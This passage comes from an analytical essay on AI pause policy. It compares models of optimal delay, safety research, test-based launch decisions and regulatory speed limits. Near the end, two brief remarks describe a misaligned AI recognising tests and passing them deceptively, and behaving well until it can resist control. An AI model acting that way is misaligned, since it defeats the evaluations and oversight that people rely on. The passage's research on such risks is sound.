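| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 26.4 years |
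| Falls to 1 in 1,400, with a lower discount rate | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 43.0 years |

Doubling the death rate has little effect at an initial risk of 50%, because progress in the first 16 months is fast enough to justify waiting at either death rate. Lowering the death rate to that of healthy young adults removes almost all of the deaths that would occur during the wait. The main remaining reason to launch sooner is impatience for the better life that a launch would bring, so the discount rate makes a large difference in the last two rows.

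People could change their plans before the death rate falls. If they became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could expect to survive a long delay. About as many people would then die during a fifty-year wait as in five years at today's death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to less than ten years at today's rate. Anyone who favours a long delay but also cares about people now alive therefore has a strong reason to support research on ageing that does not depend on AGI.

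### When research also makes waiting safer

In the basic model, safety research does not reduce the hazard of waiting. This assumption is reasonable if the hazard is disease or nuclear war, but less so if it comes from AI systems already in use. In Gan's model, research can make those systems safer.

In that model, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by mA − w per month, where A is the hazard still ahead in development, m is the proportion of it that a month of research removes, and w is the monthly hazard from the current system. Gan also calculates the effect of a pause of any length, assuming the laboratory then resumes the same development path.

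During a pause of δ months, the hazard from the current system falls from w to we^(−mδ), so the pause adds w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m to the cumulative hazard. Afterwards, everything still ahead is smaller by the factor e^(−mδ), which saves A(1 − e^(−mδ)). The net reduction is

[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × (mA − w).

The part in square brackets grows as the pause lengthens, while mA − w stays the same. If the first month of a pause is worthwhile, every later month is too, and there is no best length. Research shrinks the benefit and the cost in the same proportion, so the benefit stays larger. If research achieves nothing, each month of the pause adds w.

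With Gan's main numbers, a pause at the start of development has these effects.

| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 8.5% |
| 5 years | 3.4% |
| No end | 2.7% |

After five years, further delay gains almost nothing, but the model still contains no reason to stop. Gan adds one from outside the model, a 12-month limit on delay.

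A hazard that AI safety research cannot reduce would also supply an end point. If this outside hazard is ν a month, the pause should continue until the monthly saving, (mA − w)e^(−mδ), has fallen to ν. The best length is therefore

δ = (1/m) × ln[(mA − w)/ν].

With Gan's numbers, m is 0.0861 and mA − w is 0.117. Adding Binder's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year gives a best pause of 84 months. Adding ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year gives 47 months, during which about 9% of the people now alive would die. The remaining chance of a catastrophe from AI is 2.8% after the 84-month pause and 5.0% after the 47-month pause.

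The 47-month pause is 16 months longer than the 31 months the basic model gave for the same combination of dangers. Gan's form gives a longer delay partly because the danger from the current system shrinks during the wait, and partly because research lowers a high risk more slowly when it acts on cumulative hazard. The difference is considerable for a government planning a pause, but small compared with the decades that can separate the results of the other shapes.

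Impatience can also set the limit on delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how fast three laboratories would go under a common rule that served their joint interests. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1% instead of 75%. The laboratories discount future rewards by 0.25% a month, which has the same effect in the pause formula as an outside hazard of that size. The formula then gives a best pause of 45 months, close to the 51 months that the common rule adds by slowing research.

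### Early or late?

In Gan's main scenario, a pause helps most at the start of development and does harm if it comes late enough. The cutoff depends on how the laboratory uses its computing power. If the laboratory moves its capability research to safety, a one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.255, and pausing remains useful until month 16.7 of an 18-month development period. If it gives all its computing power to customers, safety research runs at half its usual speed, and pausing stops being useful at month 14.8.

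This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, so Gan tests two changes that should favour a late pause. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. In the other, half of what researchers learn from early systems no longer applies to the final one. The pause lasts 12 months, during which capability research shifts to safety.

| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
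|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even with both changes, waiting for the best moment lowers the risk by only three more percentage points. Bostrom's burst is much larger. His λ jumps from 0.05 or 0.1 to 1.2 when AGI becomes available, which is 12 to 24 times its earlier value. His model also favors his advice by leaving out the danger of the finished system during the pause, and that danger makes late pauses harmful in Gan's scenario. People who disagree about when to pause may therefore agree about how long the pause should last. Their disagreement may be about how much researchers can learn only from the finished system and how safely they can keep it while they learn.

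A laboratory can also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's calibration, halving the share of computing power used for capability research lengthens development only from 18 to 22.1 months, because total computing power keeps growing. At full speed, each month of delay gained this way lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083, while a one-month pause at the start, with the usual share of safety research, lowers it by 0.117.

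Slowing down can even add risk. Suppose all of the danger comes from having AI systems in use, none comes from building stronger ones, and the weakest system is as dangerous as the strongest. Safety knowledge then depends only on how much time has passed, so the hazard at any date is the same on a fast path as on a slow one, but the slow path lasts longer and so accumulates more risk. The case for slowing down therefore holds only if stronger systems are more dangerous or building them is itself dangerous.

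## How should one choose without knowing which numbers are right?

A wrong estimate of the hazard can do more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose a society knows that the initial risk is 50% and that λ is 0.1, but humanity's hazard of waiting could be either 0.1% or 2.5% a year. The lower figure is Binder's. The higher one might be right if, for example, only a fragile agreement prevented a reckless race to build AI. The best delay is 39.2 years in the first case and 9.2 years in the second. In the table, regret is how many percentage points worse a delay does than the best delay for that hazard.

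| Delay | Chance of success at a 0.1% hazard | Chance of success at a 2.5% hazard | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 45 | 14 |
| 9.2 years | 79% | 64% | 16 | 0 |
| 18 years | 90% | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| 39.2 years | 95% | 37% | 0 | 26 |

Waiting 39 years produces a regret of 26 points if the hazard is really 2.5%, while launching after nine years produces a regret of 16 points if it is really 0.1%. A delay of about 18 years minimizes the larger regret, and the regret is then about 5 points in either case.

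This criterion, called minimax regret, needs no probabilities, but it assumes that a lost percentage point of survival matters equally in both cases. That is reasonable if the two hazards are rival estimates of the same danger. If the 2.5% is ordinary mortality, the balance at 18 years means little until somebody decides how many points of one person's survival are worth one point of humanity's.

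The answer also depends on which cases are listed. Adding a hazard of 0.01% lengthens the delay only from 18 years to 19.5. Adding a hazard of 10%, at which an immediate launch is best, shortens the delay to less than nine years, even if the 10% figure is almost certainly wrong. The list also matters when Gan uses this criterion to divide computing power. Without the cases in which safety research also speeds up AI development, the largest regret would be at most 0.15 points.

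Someone willing to assign probabilities to the two hazards can instead choose the launch date with the highest average chance of success. If the hazards are equally likely, the best delay is 16.5 years, close to the minimax answer. The best delay rises to 31.5 years if the lower hazard has a 90% probability and falls to about ten years if it has a 10% probability.

### Average the outcomes, not the delays

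If the two hazards are equally likely, averaging their recommended delays gives too long a wait. The mean delay of 24.2 years gives an average chance of success of 72.7%, while waiting 16.5 years gives 74.4%. The mean doesn't account for how much a society loses by missing each recommended date, and here waiting too long at the high hazard loses more than waiting too little at the low one.

When the rate of safety progress, λ, is uncertain, averaging the best delays for each possible rate can give too short a delay. Suppose the hazard is 0.1%, the initial risk is 50%, and λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. The best delays are then 6.2 and 170 years, which average 88 years. The table compares several delays that the society could fix in advance.

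| Fixed delay | Chance of success if λ is 1 | Chance of success if λ is 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 years, best for fast progress | 99.3% | 52.7% | 76.0% |
| 11 years, best for the average rate | 98.9% | 54.6% | 76.7% |
| 88 years, mean of the two delays | 91.5% | 72.6% | 82.1% |
| 101 years, best on average | 90.4% | 73.9% | 82.2% |
| 170 years, best for slow progress | 84.3% | 76.7% | 80.5% |

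The 88-year delay does almost as well as the best one in this case, but only by luck. Averaging the two rates before choosing a delay does much worse, because a λ of 0.505 implies that the risk will be negligible after 11 years, when there is still an even chance that the risk is about 45%.

The average chance of success depends on the average risk, which falls quickly at first and then slowly. After ten years, fast research would have removed nearly all of the danger, so practically all of the remaining average risk, 22.6%, comes from the possibility that research is slow. From then on, the only reason to wait is that possibility. If slow progress has probability p and a rate of λ_s, the best long delay is therefore

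t = (1/λ_s) × ln[p × r0 × (1 + λ_s/μ)].

The fixed delay is 101 years when p is one half and 32 years when p is one quarter. The case for a century-long fixed delay therefore depends heavily on how likely very slow progress is, which is hard to judge.

The same thing happens with a continuous range of rates. Suppose λ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, so small values are most likely but large ones are possible. The average risk after t years is then exactly 50% / (1 + t/10), which is the diminishing-returns path from the previous section. At a hazard of 0.1%, the best fixed delay is 63 years instead of 39, even though research progress is steady whatever the value of λ.

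At a hazard of 2.5%, slow progress no longer justifies a long wait. The best delay is 3.0 years if λ is 1 and zero if λ is 0.01. If the two rates are equally likely, the best fixed delay is 2.7 years. That wait removes most of the danger if research is fast, and although it achieves little if research is slow, it is short. Waiting 1.5 years instead, the mean of the two delays, would lower the average chance of success from 69% to 67%.

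However, a society doesn't have to fix the delay in advance. In the example with a 0.1% hazard, fast research would have cut the risk to 0.1% by year six, while slow research would have left it at 47%. Even a crude assessment would probably be enough to distinguish the two. A society that learned the true rate by year six could launch at once if progress was fast and wait until year 170 if it was slow. Its average chance of success would be 88%, almost six points higher than with the best fixed delay.

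### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom works out such a policy for an unknown initial risk. In his model, the initial chance that a launch would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Research lowers the risk on the multiphase schedule described earlier, with a burst of progress once AGI exists.

From then on, developers run a test each time research has cut the risk by 20% since the last one. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r. The developers then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possible risk by its chance of producing that result and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. About every 18 days, they decide whether to launch or keep waiting. Bostrom finds the best choice for each date and set of beliefs by working backwards from the end of the period.

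If AGI is ready now, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The second test comes at about seven months. Two passes lower the estimate to 13%, while two failures leave it at 56%. Tests then become rare because research slows. If later progress is 5% a year, the third test comes after 1.7 years and the fourth after six.

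The next table shows the average pause, counted from when AGI becomes available, for systems with different true risks. The headings refer to the risk today, before any research done ahead of AGI lowers it.

| Research before AGI | Later progress | 1% risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, AGI is ready now | 5% a year | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.9 years |
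| None, AGI is ready now | 10% a year | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 5.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 5 years at 10% a year | 10% a year | 4.7 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 20 years at 10% a year | 10% a year | None | None | 1.9 months | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.4 months |

Not knowing the risk delays launch even when the system is safe. If developers knew that the risk was 1%, they would launch immediately, but in the first row they take an average of 1.4 years to become confident enough. When the risk is 99%, they wait 8.9 years, compared with 6.3 if they knew the risk. The extra time is worthwhile only because another test might change the decision.

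Bostrom measures what the tests contribute by comparing this policy with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same seven possibilities but learns nothing. "Value" here means how much expected life is worth to people now alive, assuming that future years are discounted, life is better after launch, and each extra year adds less value than the one before.

| Research before AGI | Later progress | Fixed pause | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests | Gain in value |
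|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| None | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years at 5% | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 years at 10% | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 years at 5% | 5% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 years at 10% | 10% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
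| 20 years at 5% | 5% | 1.3 years | 11 months | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 years at 10% | 10% | 3.6 months | 3 months | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Testing doesn't always lead to more caution. In the second row, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the average risk at launch, but people still benefit because systems that pass can launch sooner. In the fourth row, testing doubles the average pause and lowers the risk by 3.6 points. After twenty years of research before AGI, the danger is already fairly low and tests add little.

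Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests being few and crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not reliably a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests might also show researchers what to fix, a benefit the model leaves out.

Other assumptions may make the tests look better than they are. One is that the developers know exactly how fast research lowers the risk, the rate that matters most in many earlier comparisons. Another is that each test gives new evidence. If the second test only repeated the first, passing both would leave the estimated risk at 19% instead of 13%. A misaligned system that recognised the tests could pass them all, and developers following the updating rule would become more confident with each pass. As Bostrom stresses, testing also helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

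### Promising both a safety limit and a deadline

A regulator may have to write rules before any such evidence arrives. The regulator in Gan's scenario wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard from AI and a 12-month deadline on delay, without knowing how productive safety research is. The ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, which is close to the 1% per company that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. The deadline applies to every level of capability because a rival could otherwise overtake the leading laboratory before the final level.

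However the regulator schedules the research, no rule can keep both of these promises unless safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgements. This minimum, calculated earlier, would rise to 0.67 if the ceiling were halved and fall to 0.41 if a second year of delay were allowed.

Since this minimum leaves no computing power for development, Gan also finds a policy that would work in practice. For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety.

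This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the inferred value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8%. Developing at full speed would carry a 75% chance even if productivity equaled the inferred value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, nobody has shown whether both promises can be kept.

In exchange for this safety, customers receive no services until development ends in month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the inferred value, the version with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1% over five years. At the inferred productivity, that version would leave the same 8% chance of catastrophe, while the version with the larger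 loss would lower it to 2%.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard gives weak protection on its own, since a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learning first does much better because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. If the regulator instead enforces the ceiling by slowing development whenever the hazard exceeds it, the ceiling can raise the total risk when research is unproductive. At a quarter of the inferred productivity, development runs 52 months late and the chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points, because the lower monthly hazard lasts much longer. In this comparison, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk.

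By contrast, a rule that fixes the shares of computing power makes development dates certain, but the risk depends on how productive research turns out to be. In one example, capability research gets 7.7% of computing power, safety research gets 25%, and customers get the rest. If research is a quarter as productive as inferred, this split lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the slower development raises that chance by 5 points.

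Learning first also depends on early research remaining useful for later systems. If half of that knowledge stopped applying by the end of development, the policy would need 1.07 times the inferred productivity. The minimum for any policy would be 0.49 times, and between those two figures nobody knows whether the promises can be kept. The guarantee also assumes that laboratories comply and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. Most importantly, the regulator still needs a lower limit on the productivity of safety research, so it must defend a worst case instead of a best estimate.

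### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may also be unsure what a company knows and how much it cares about harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that is either beneficial or harmful and that a company can scale up but never scale back. Scaling it up reveals how it behaves but risks irreversible harm, while waiting may also bring information but postpones the benefits. Bostrom's tests involve only learning by waiting, since a launch in that model happens all at once.

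One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would scale the technology if it had direct control. That level becomes a cap, and the company may choose any level up to it without penalty. As new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates how far to raise the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than direct control. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. In the model, the company takes a larger share of the gains than society does, or bears a smaller share of the harm, so any evidence that persuades it to hold back is bad enough that society benefits too. The cap therefore does at least as well as direct control, whatever the company has learned.

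Their second theorem concerns whether a regulator would stick to its policy. A company might act strategically if it expected the rules to change, and a regulator might no longer have a reason to carry out an earlier threat. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This is useful for governments because they can rarely bind their successors.

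The result also holds when safety research is included. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become beneficial at some rate, perhaps more slowly once it is widely used. To calculate the cap, the regulator needs that rate, a starting probability that the technology is harmful, and estimates of the possible gains and losses. The policy protects against ignorance of the company's information and motives, but not against uncertainty about safety progress. The paper gives no numerical cap, so it cannot settle whether the right delay is months or decades.

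The guarantee also requires that the company and the regulator start with the same beliefs, that the company know at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator be able to enforce the cap. The model contains a single company, so it leaves out the danger that a rival outside the regulator's reach will go faster. If the company held back for selfish reasons, such as protecting an older product, its restraint would no longer be tied to society's interest.

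The right cap depends on how much a small step reveals about a larger one. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from further scaling and it caused no significant harm. But a good record at small scale is reassuring only if larger systems behave similarly. If a misaligned system would behave well until it was powerful enough to resist control, scaling up gradually could give false reassurance, and the regulator would have to rely on what it could learn by waiting.
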